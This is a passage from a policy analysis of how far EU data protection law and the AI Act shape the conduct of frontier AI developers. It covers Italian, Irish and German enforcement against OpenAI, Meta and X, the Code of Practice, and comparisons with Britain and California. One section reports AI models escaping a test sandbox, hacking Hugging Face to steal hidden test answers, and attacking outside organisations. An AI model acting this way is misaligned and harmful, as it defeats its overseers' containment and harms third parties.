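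A delay shows leverage if the developer uses the time to change the product because of the rule. To establish this, a researcher would need to know whether the product eventually arrived, how it differed from the version first released in the United States, and whether the developer had planned those differences before the authority asked for them. Letters between the company and the authority would be the best evidence. Knowing whether users elsewhere got the changes would also help.

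Google's chatbot Bard looks most like a case of regulatory leverage. Google initially held it back from the EU because of the GDPR, then launched it there later in 2023 after talks with the Irish authority and other European regulators. We would still need to know what Google changed as a result to measure how much influence they had. Claude's web app arrived with a new legal structure and a new retention period, but nothing shows that an authority asked for either.

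Meta's decision on Llama is the clearest example of a developer giving up part of the market. Meta withheld the multimodal model from the EU but released it elsewhere, and the EU is not known to have secured any improvement to it. Meta gave up very little of its European business, though. It kept Facebook and Instagram running there, so it remained subject to European regulators and could still face fines based on its worldwide revenue.

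Counts of delays leave out the cases in which a regulator has the most influence. If a developer builds the European requirements into a model from the start and launches it everywhere on the same day, there is no delay to count. There is also none if the developer ignores the rule and the authorities do nothing. The lack of delays in early 2026 fits either explanation, and only comparing the products with what the authorities had demanded could show which is right.

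## Have data protection authorities changed how frontier developers behave?

Data protection authorities have intervened publicly against OpenAI, Meta, X and DeepSeek, so outsiders can check at least some of what these companies changed. The authorities got results fastest when they stopped a service or threatened to, and fines achieved much less. Most of the changes seem to have applied only in Europe.

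### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended access in Italy. The Garante also objected to the model's training, the poor information given to users and the lack of age checks. On 11 April it suspended the order on condition that OpenAI make several changes, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

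OpenAI complied within weeks. It published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The age check was for Italy, but OpenAI offered the training opt-out to ChatGPT users worldwide on 25 April 2023, when Italians still had no access to the service.

The switch is probably the best example of a Brussels Effect on a frontier developer, though OpenAI might have built it anyway. On 1 March, before the Italian order, OpenAI had stopped training on API customers' data unless they agreed to it. Businesses clearly cared about the issue, and consumers might have got the same choice later without the order, which probably brought the switch forward.

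The Cross-Border Data Forum article also attributes OpenAI's decision to establish itself in Europe to pressure from the authorities. But OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, so the order can't have caused the incorporation.

Italy obtained changes from OpenAI in about a month, even though it had no frontier developer and presumably supplied a small share of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI may have been worried about the rest of Europe, since authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations that spring.

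The later fine was less successful. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal ground (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

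When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's European base and became its lead authority. The court held that unfinished cases then had to move to the DPC, even if they concerned earlier conduct. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land reports that other authorities had already transferred their files to the DPC.

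The fine was only about 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so losing it matters less than losing a decision on whether the training was legal. The annulment did not require OpenAI to reverse any of its 2023 changes.

### Meta's pause

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The DPC raised concerns, and in June the campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta then paused the plan, a decision the DPC welcomed in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). Training did not begin until 27 May 2025.

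Meta used the time to change its plan. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists a longer notice period, clearer notifications, and an easier objection form that worked inside the apps and across Europe. Meta also added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. The DPC asked for a report, due in October 2025, on how well these safeguards worked.

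The DPC improved the terms on which Meta trains on people's posts, but Meta still does not ask for consent and includes anyone who does not opt out.

The plan's scope is also less clear than "public posts" suggests. The legal scholar Pesch (2025) reports in *AI hot mess* that noyb understood Meta's first version to also cover non-public data, and that Meta limited its plan to public content within days of the complaints. Yet in September 2025, Meta stated in its objection form that it could also use private messages if someone in the chat shared them with its AI, so a person can end up in the training data because of a friend's decision.

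Meta did not pause its training on Americans' public posts or give Americans a comparable objection form. Americans might benefit from the output filters, since Meta can apply the same filters everywhere it offers a model, but the DPC did not say whether Meta does.

### What the European Data Protection Board decided

The DPC used the pause to ask the European Data Protection Board for a common position on AI models. The resulting December 2024 opinion allows developers to rely on legitimate interest if they pass the test described earlier. It also gives authorities more detail on what to look for.

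A model can hold someone's personal data without containing a readable record about them. According to the EDPB, training can leave personal information "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous, but the developer of a general chatbot can try to show that the risk of someone extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

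Frontier developers may struggle to show that their models do not expose personal data. Pesch cites research that extracted training data from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude, and reports that data extracted from language models includes personal contact details. Researchers still know little about how much models memorise or how well preventive measures work.

The Board suggested safeguards that could tip the balance in favour of legitimate interest, as long as the law doesn't already require them:

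- Waiting between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to object.
- Letting people opt out without giving a reason, which goes beyond the GDPR's ordinary right to object.
- Replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, or leaving out websites that object to scraping.
- Letting people report that a model has repeated their data, and then trying to make it unlearn the data.

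A line in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people expected their data to be used for training. This matters most for scraped web pages, because the people who appear there may have no relationship with the developer, whereas Meta could at least notify its own users.

If the training was unlawful, an authority can fine the developer, order it to pause, or make it delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is impossible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model. It has to judge whether such an order is proportionate, based on factors such as how serious the breach was, how many people's data it involved, and whether retraining would fix the problem.

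Suppose a developer unlawfully trains a model on posts from a patients' forum. An order to delete the posts could also stop the developer from running the model, unless the developer can prove the model is anonymous. This gives developers a good reason to prevent models from memorising personal data. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so people outside Europe would benefit too.

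The opinion does not address sensitive data, one of the hardest problems. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that if a firm collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, a single sensitive item makes it unlawful to process the whole dataset, unless an exception applies. A large web crawl is bound to mention someone's illness or religion, so a strict reading of the ruling would make most training on web data unlawful. There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it doesn't cover what a neighbour or a newspaper published about them.

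### German courts let the training go ahead

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training shortly before it began. The court refused on 23 May 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the judges accepted that developing and marketing an AI assistant was a legitimate interest, and believed Meta's claim that alternatives such as synthetic data would not work as well. They also gave weight to the removal of names and phone numbers, the chance to object in advance, and the fact that the posts were already public.

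The court also took a permissive view of sensitive data. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court considers people who post about their own health or politics on a public account to have made that information public themselves.

Pesch criticises the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page DPC press release, issued the night before the hearing, that contained no legal reasoning. These are serious objections, but the court had little time and was deciding only whether to grant a temporary injunction. Its ruling therefore weakly supports the view that training on social media posts is lawful in general.

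The data protection authority in Hamburg, where Meta has an office, had planned to bar Meta from training on German users' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It dropped the plan after Meta won in court, to keep the European position consistent. The concessions that the DPC had obtained from Meta helped Meta win that case, and the ruling then stopped a stricter authority from acting.

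In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a second application because the Dutch foundation that brought it had waited too long. PPC Land reports that the judges still found that Meta's training inevitably captures children's data, because adults post about children. Meta's exclusion of minors' accounts doesn't prevent this.

### X and Grok

The DPC was stricter with X, whose public posts xAI uses to train its Grok models. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court, the first time any lead authority had used this power over AI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

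X's promise covered only European posts it had used between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and was not a permanent ban on such training. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The inquiry doesn't prove that X broke its promise, but the court case had evidently not settled whether such training was lawful.

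On 17 February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry, into Grok's output. X users had apparently asked Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The DPC is examining whether X built data protection into the product and assessed the risks in advance, as the GDPR requires. This inquiry is closer to model safety than any of the disputes about training data, because it concerns what users can do with the model.

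If X restricts Grok's image tools, it will be hard to credit the DPC alone. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) also lists an EU investigation under a different law, a probe by Britain's data protection authority, a French police raid, and bans in Indonesia and Malaysia.

### DeepSeek left Italy but returned to South Korea

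In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had replied to the regulator's questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, and the Garante is not known to have obtained any change to the product.

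OpenAI was selling subscriptions and planning to expand in Europe, so it had a much stronger reason than DeepSeek to satisfy the Garante. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so an Italian company can run one on its own servers without using DeepSeek's app.

South Korea's data protection authority had more success with DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and restored them in April after changing how it handled Korean users' data. The difference shows that an authority's influence depends heavily on the developer's willingness to deal with it. DeepSeek has not avoided European regulators altogether, since the DPC lists it among the companies whose AI it has supervised.

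### Do similar laws elsewhere add to the pressure?

Brazil is a good test because its data law closely follows the GDPR. In July 2024, a few weeks after Meta's pause in Europe, the Brazilian authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts or pay 50,000 reais a day. Meta switched off some of its AI tools in Brazil. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object.

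The fine would have cost Meta only about $3 million a year, so it can't explain the company's reaction. The order itself and the bad publicity probably mattered more. Brazil took two months to get terms similar to those Ireland got in eleven, though it could build on arguments Europeans had already made.

Authorities can also act under laws that the GDPR did little to shape. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reports. Canada's federal privacy law dates from 2000, before the GDPR existed.

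If more countries adopt similar rules, offering one version everywhere should become more attractive to developers. So far, they can still vary their products by country. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts and other content in most countries, but not in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Strict laws in these rich markets protected the people living there but did not change the default for Americans.

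### Changes before launch

The DPC does most of its work with AI developers in private. Between 2021 and 2025, it dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process meant to identify serious risks before a product reaches the European market.

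Regulators therefore already have some of the early access that the first section counted as a form of influence, and they mostly use it to discuss data rights. About 72% of the DPC's supervision decisions involved transparency, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

The clearest case of early influence concerns AI agents, which can read a user's email and messages to act for them. Several large technology companies had planned to train models on private messages accessed this way. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) told them that such training would violate the GDPR, and on 4 December 2026 it announced that they had promised not to do it (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026).

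These commitments are stronger evidence of leverage than a new objection form, because the companies gave up data they wanted. They would protect people who have never used an agent but have written to someone who does. However, the DPC is reporting its own success, and it neither named the companies nor said whether the promises apply outside Europe. It is also too early to know whether the companies will keep them.

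### European and American settings compared

The DPC's interventions gave Europeans an advantage at Meta, but at OpenAI and Anthropic, users' main control over their conversations has been much the same on both sides of the Atlantic. The table shows the choices the companies introduced for consumers and the year each applied.

| Choice | Europeans | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ChatGPT conversations out of training (2023) | Yes, by changing a setting | Same setting |
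| Keep Claude conversations out of training (2025) | Yes, by changing a setting | Same setting |
| Keep public Facebook and Instagram posts out of training (2025) | Yes, by submitting a form | No comparable form |

In each case, the company could use the data unless the person opted out. Anthropic moved to this default while the GDPR was in force. Until 2025 it did not normally train on consumers' conversations, but it then introduced a training setting that was already on when users first saw it. European law may have helped give people a choice, but it did not make the more private option the default.

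Deleting a conversation also does less than many users probably expect, because it removes the stored text but doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Objections have the same limit. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) that objections made after May 2025 would affect only future training, because developers cannot ordinarily remove individual data from a finished model. People who missed the deadline still have a right to object, but Meta can't easily apply it to data already used without retraining the model.

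An objection made on time stops Meta from using a person's own posts, but Meta may still use friends' posts that mention that person. People without an account don't receive the in-app notification.

### Slow cases and weak enforcement

No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, more than three years later. The Cross-Border Data Forum article contrasts this with the large amount of guidance authorities have produced. Companies know roughly what regulators want, but there are few decisions to show what happens if they refuse.

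Fines are often overturned or remain unpaid for years. In the same month as the OpenAI decision, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The campaign group noyb says that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies, and many of the rest are still under appeal.

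The lead-authority system makes it harder for a single country to act quickly. Developers can more easily agree on changes before a launch when they deal with one authority, but a weak lead authority can hold back the others. Critics already doubt the independence of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and in 2025 a commissioner joined it who had worked at Meta for nearly eight years. Its actions against Meta and X show that it does intervene, though usually by negotiating rather than issuing a final decision.

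Data protection authorities have little influence over catastrophic risks. None of these interventions required a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to protect the model from theft. The Grok inquiry shows that the GDPR can apply to harmful outputs when they involve an identifiable person's data.

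## Does Europe's leverage extend to the safety of frontier models?

The EU's authority over dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks comes mainly from the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had questioned the leading developers and was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is not known to have fined either company or required either to change a model.

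### What the AI Act asks of developers

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how they trained and tested it, and give authorities this information on request. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the text of the rule with explanatory notes, providers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

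The Act imposes stricter duties on models with systemic risk, meaning those whose most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, it presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The dangers include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

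Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep intruders out. Several of these duties are hard to confine to Europe.

| Duty | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Partly, because filters can differ by country but changes to the model itself reach everyone |
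| Protect the model and its hardware | No, because a thief could use a stolen model anywhere |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No, because anyone can read it |

Bradford argues that rules spread abroad when companies find it costly to split their products by market, so safety rules should spread more easily than privacy settings. If the EU got OpenAI to guard its models better, Americans would benefit just as much as Europeans.

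It is harder to tell whether developers would have taken these steps anyway. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's abilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both appeared more than a year and a half before the AI Act's duties applied, so the Act deserves little credit for the basic idea of testing models for dangerous abilities. The Act matters more for what happens later, because a company can weaken its own policy whenever it likes but can't change its legal duties, and an outside body can now ask for proof that it meets them.

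### Who signed the Code of Practice?

The Act describes its duties only briefly, so independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Act still binds companies that don't sign the Code, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

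The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. No Chinese developer is on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta thought the Code restricted innovation.

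*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gave companies a practical reason to sign. It also reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that they had a choice. xAI's partial signature suggests that it found the safety commitments easier to accept than those on copyright and transparency, perhaps because they were closer to what it already planned to do.

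### What can the Commission do to a developer?

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a risk. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may talk to the developer first, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

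The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. The calculation uses the previous financial year, so a fine on Anthropic in 2027 would depend on its 2026 revenue. By Sacra's figures, its revenue in the first and third quarters of 2026 alone would put the maximum above $650 million.

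A developer risks the same fine if it gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Stonewalling the AI Office is therefore costly, even before anyone has shown that a model is unsafe.

Lawyers disagree about how much the power to restrict models matters. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer withdraw a model, but the penalty for refusing is a fine. A rich developer could in theory pay the fine and keep selling the model, but European banks and hospitals would probably hesitate to buy it after such a request. The threat is weaker against models that anyone can download, because copies stay online after a withdrawal.

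Staffing is a more immediate limit. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources didn't match its tasks. The Office can also call on the 60 independent experts on the European Commission's Scientific Panel, who held a special meeting in October about models escaping human control.

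The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models before August, including Anthropic's Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said access would become mandatory once the new powers applied, Agence Europe reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, but the United States had lifted its export controls by then. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the AI Act was the reason.

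### Training data summaries

The duty to publish a training data summary was the easiest one for outsiders to check. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reported finding 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. They left out older models whose deadline is in 2027. These numbers don't give a compliance rate, because a single summary can cover several models.

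Most of the 38 summaries evaluated got a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The official template asks which websites a company collected data from, but no company named them, so readers can't find out whether a model was trained on a particular patients' forum.

Some of the missing summaries may not be violations. OpenAI published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. AIAL accepts that OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol was built on Luna and doesn't differ much from it. The researchers found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, even though DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models.

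The results suggest that the EU can more easily get foreign companies to publish a document than to reveal information they want to keep private. Companies had little commercial reason to publish such summaries, so even the poor ones probably exist because of regulation. The AI Office has since asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright, including the summaries, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

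### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reports that they were trying to steal the hidden answers to their test. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

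Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to selected developers around the start of September. It asked how they protected their models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitored use after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the escapes. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

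The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission's official position was still that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Any improvements the companies now make to their test environments will be difficult to credit to the EU alone. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October, the same day Virkkunen spoke publicly about the European requests. The companies also have their own reasons to stop their models from hacking other firms, including lawsuits.

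### Does the Act cover testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not planned for their tests to reach the real world.

Scannell thinks the exemption clearly applies. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of a Euronews report, he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent enters service by escaping. A Commission official answered that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in Europe, so on the official's view the Act covers OpenAI's breach.

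The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has similarly argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. That argument is plausible for a model that a developer's engineers use every day to write code. It fits the summer's incidents less well, because the models escaped while the companies were testing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) accepts that experiments before deployment do not by themselves bring a model under the Act.

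On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better argument for a model that no one has released. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU, and a break-in does not fit that definition well. But Article 55 favours the Commission, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's case also depends partly on which models escaped. MLex describes OpenAI's as unreleased, but The Next Web says that one was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test, OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on an exemption for work done before release.

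How early the EU can intervene will largely depend on how the courts read the exemption. If they read it broadly, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without answering to the AI Office. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the EU would then need to update the Act. A narrow reading would give the EU some influence over how American companies test models they have never sold in Europe, which is more than the GDPR has achieved on safety.

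### Are other companies and countries following the Act?

The most quoted evidence that the Act's influence is spreading comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on 2,973 companies. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47% of the firms that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU.

The 47% represents a small number of firms. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. That makes about 205 firms, of which about 96, or 3% of the whole sample, are based outside the EU. The 47% also depends on how many non-EU companies were in the sample. If they made up 80%, for example, only about 4% of them would have cited the Act, compared with 18% of EU companies.

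A company that cites the Act doesn't necessarily follow it, or treat people outside Europe any differently. It may mention the Act to warn investors about possible fines, or because it has customers in Europe and has to comply there. The same research found that only 12.4% of companies required a human to review individual AI decisions. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so the survey is weak evidence about safety testing at OpenAI or Google.

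Few countries have copied the Act. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 that places extra duties on high-impact uses, but AI laws have not spread the way data privacy laws did alongside the GDPR. The United States still has no general federal AI law, although some states have passed safety laws. China is promoting an alternative, and 29 countries have joined its new organisation for cooperation on AI.

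Europe has barely begun to enforce the Act, so it is early to judge. A government that wants to copy a tested law would do better to wait.

### Could the Act spread weaker protection of rights?

While the EU was still finalising the Act, the legal scholars Almada and Radu argued that the Act's success abroad could undermine the values it was meant to promote. They point out that the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law.

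Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for a toaster that might catch fire, but less well for rights, because some violations are hard to quantify and others consist of many small harms. Suppose a hiring tool slightly lowers the scores of applicants with foreign names. An applicant loses little when one employer uses the tool, but if thousands do, the same people lose out repeatedly.

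The Act also leaves much of the interpretation to companies. They usually check their own high-risk systems, and private standards bodies turn the law's general requirements into technical ones. Almada and Radu argue that if other countries copy this model, they will also copy its gaps. They also feared that the EU would press for the same approach in a Council of Europe treaty on AI, which could otherwise have offered stronger protection.

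This objection to treating every copy of an EU law as a success is convincing, but it has mattered little in practice so far because so few countries have copied the AI Act. Many of the countries that might copy it also have a data privacy law, which gives people rights that the Act lacks. The objection is weaker for the dangers of frontier models. A stolen model or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid resembles an unsafe product much more than discrimination does, although the likelihood of such a theft or attack is very hard to estimate.

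### Did data law help or hurt?

The GDPR gave the EU a template for regulating foreign AI developers. Like the GDPR, the AI Act reaches companies outside the EU and bases its fines on worldwide turnover. Developers that had already hired European privacy lawyers and dealt with the Irish data protection authority also knew what to expect from a European regulator.

The AI Office enforces the new safety duties, so data protection authorities contribute little directly. That may be an advantage, because a developer cannot choose a lenient national regulator by opening an office in a particular country, and a case doesn't have to move between authorities as OpenAI's did in Italy. But the AI Office lacks the data protection authorities' years of experience, and those authorities' record of overturned and unpaid fines won't deter many developers.

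The GDPR may have weakened Europe's leverage by adding to the backlash against European regulation. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Critics such as Draghi had complained about data law and AI law together, and the Commission proposed changes to both in the same package.

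But the evidence that data law caused the delay is thin. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the main dispute in the negotiations was about machinery and medical devices, which have their own safety laws. Complaints about the GDPR probably made politicians more willing to loosen digital rules in general, but companies would have had reasons to ask for more time even without those complaints.

The delay also left the duties for frontier models in place, and the AI Office began enforcing them on schedule. The delay did more damage to the Act's chances of being copied, because other governments will have to wait longer to see how the high-risk rules work. The same amendments made the Act stricter in one respect by adding a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, the kind of misuse that led Ireland's data protection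 authority to investigate Grok.

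## Would lighter data rules bring more influence?

If strict data law reduces a jurisdiction's influence over AI developers, jurisdictions with lighter rules or gentler enforcement should have more influence, other things being equal. But jurisdictions also differ greatly in other ways. Britain, California, the US federal government and China have all got developers to act, mostly for reasons that have little to do with personal data.

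### Britain's gentler enforcement

Britain comes closest to a controlled comparison. It has much the same data law as the EU but seems to enforce it less aggressively. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on public posts in both places. That September it announced that it would go ahead in Britain, with a simpler objection form. Training in the EU started eight months later, by which time Ireland's Data Protection Commission had obtained further safeguards. As far as outsiders can tell, gentler enforcement let Meta start sooner and secured fewer safeguards for Britons, although the British authority may have won concessions that it never made public.

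Developers also delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, compared with 11% in the EU. That is good for British users, but receiving models on time and unchanged does not show that Britain has influence over AI norms.

Britain has had more effect on safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government at first left AI to existing regulators, who dealt with its uses but not its development. After ChatGPT, it set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and hosted a summit in 2023 that produced the first major declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI, but Britain still has no such law.

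The institute tests models because developers agree to it. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described weaknesses the two institutes had found in their safeguards, and said they had fixed them. The fixes probably protected users everywhere, and they count as influence if the companies would otherwise have missed the flaws. But the companies wanted to know about the flaws, so the institute did not have to overcome resistance.

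Britain has much less power when a company disagrees. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no authority could fine it over the pledge. Ritchie and colleagues think Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry. They recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI, which suggests they don't expect voluntary testing to be enough.

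Britain's data law doesn't explain the institute's access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the country has many AI researchers the institute can hire.

### California's safety law

Most leading American developers are headquartered in California, so the state should have a great deal of influence if influence depends on location. Its privacy law is lighter than the GDPR for AI developers and doesn't require them to have a legal ground for collecting web text.

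Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law, in September 2024 after the industry fought it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules and pledges, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

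A year later Newsom signed a much lighter law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic harm, explain how they apply it to new models, and report serious incidents. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they later removed it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used one.

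Developers have published frameworks to comply with SB 53, but the leading developers had been publishing such documents voluntarily since 2023. CSIS found that the heaviest state bills failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. Anthropic had written its own proposal for legislators to use. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon its policy quietly, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas OpenAI could face a fine of about $390 million under the AI Act.

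Having frontier developers nearby makes it easier for California to regulate them, but also easier for them to lobby its politicians. The EU has far fewer frontier developers to lobby it from within, and according to CSIS, its rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law.

Evidence from other American states also gives little support to the idea that data law determines a jurisdiction's influence over frontier AI norms. New York had no comprehensive privacy law when its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill, in June 2025. Illinois, which has an unusually strict law on biometric data such as face scans, went further than California by approving a bill that requires outside evaluations.

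California shows some sign of European influence. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The company evidently preferred one European standard to a separate Californian one. However, the shared elements of these rules don't all come from Brussels. Twenty companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, more than a year before the EU finished its Code.

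California's influence also depends on the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. His administration wants Congress to override them.

### American testing agreements and export powers

The US federal government has no general privacy law, and it has the most power over American developers. It has exercised that power through both voluntary agreements and orders.

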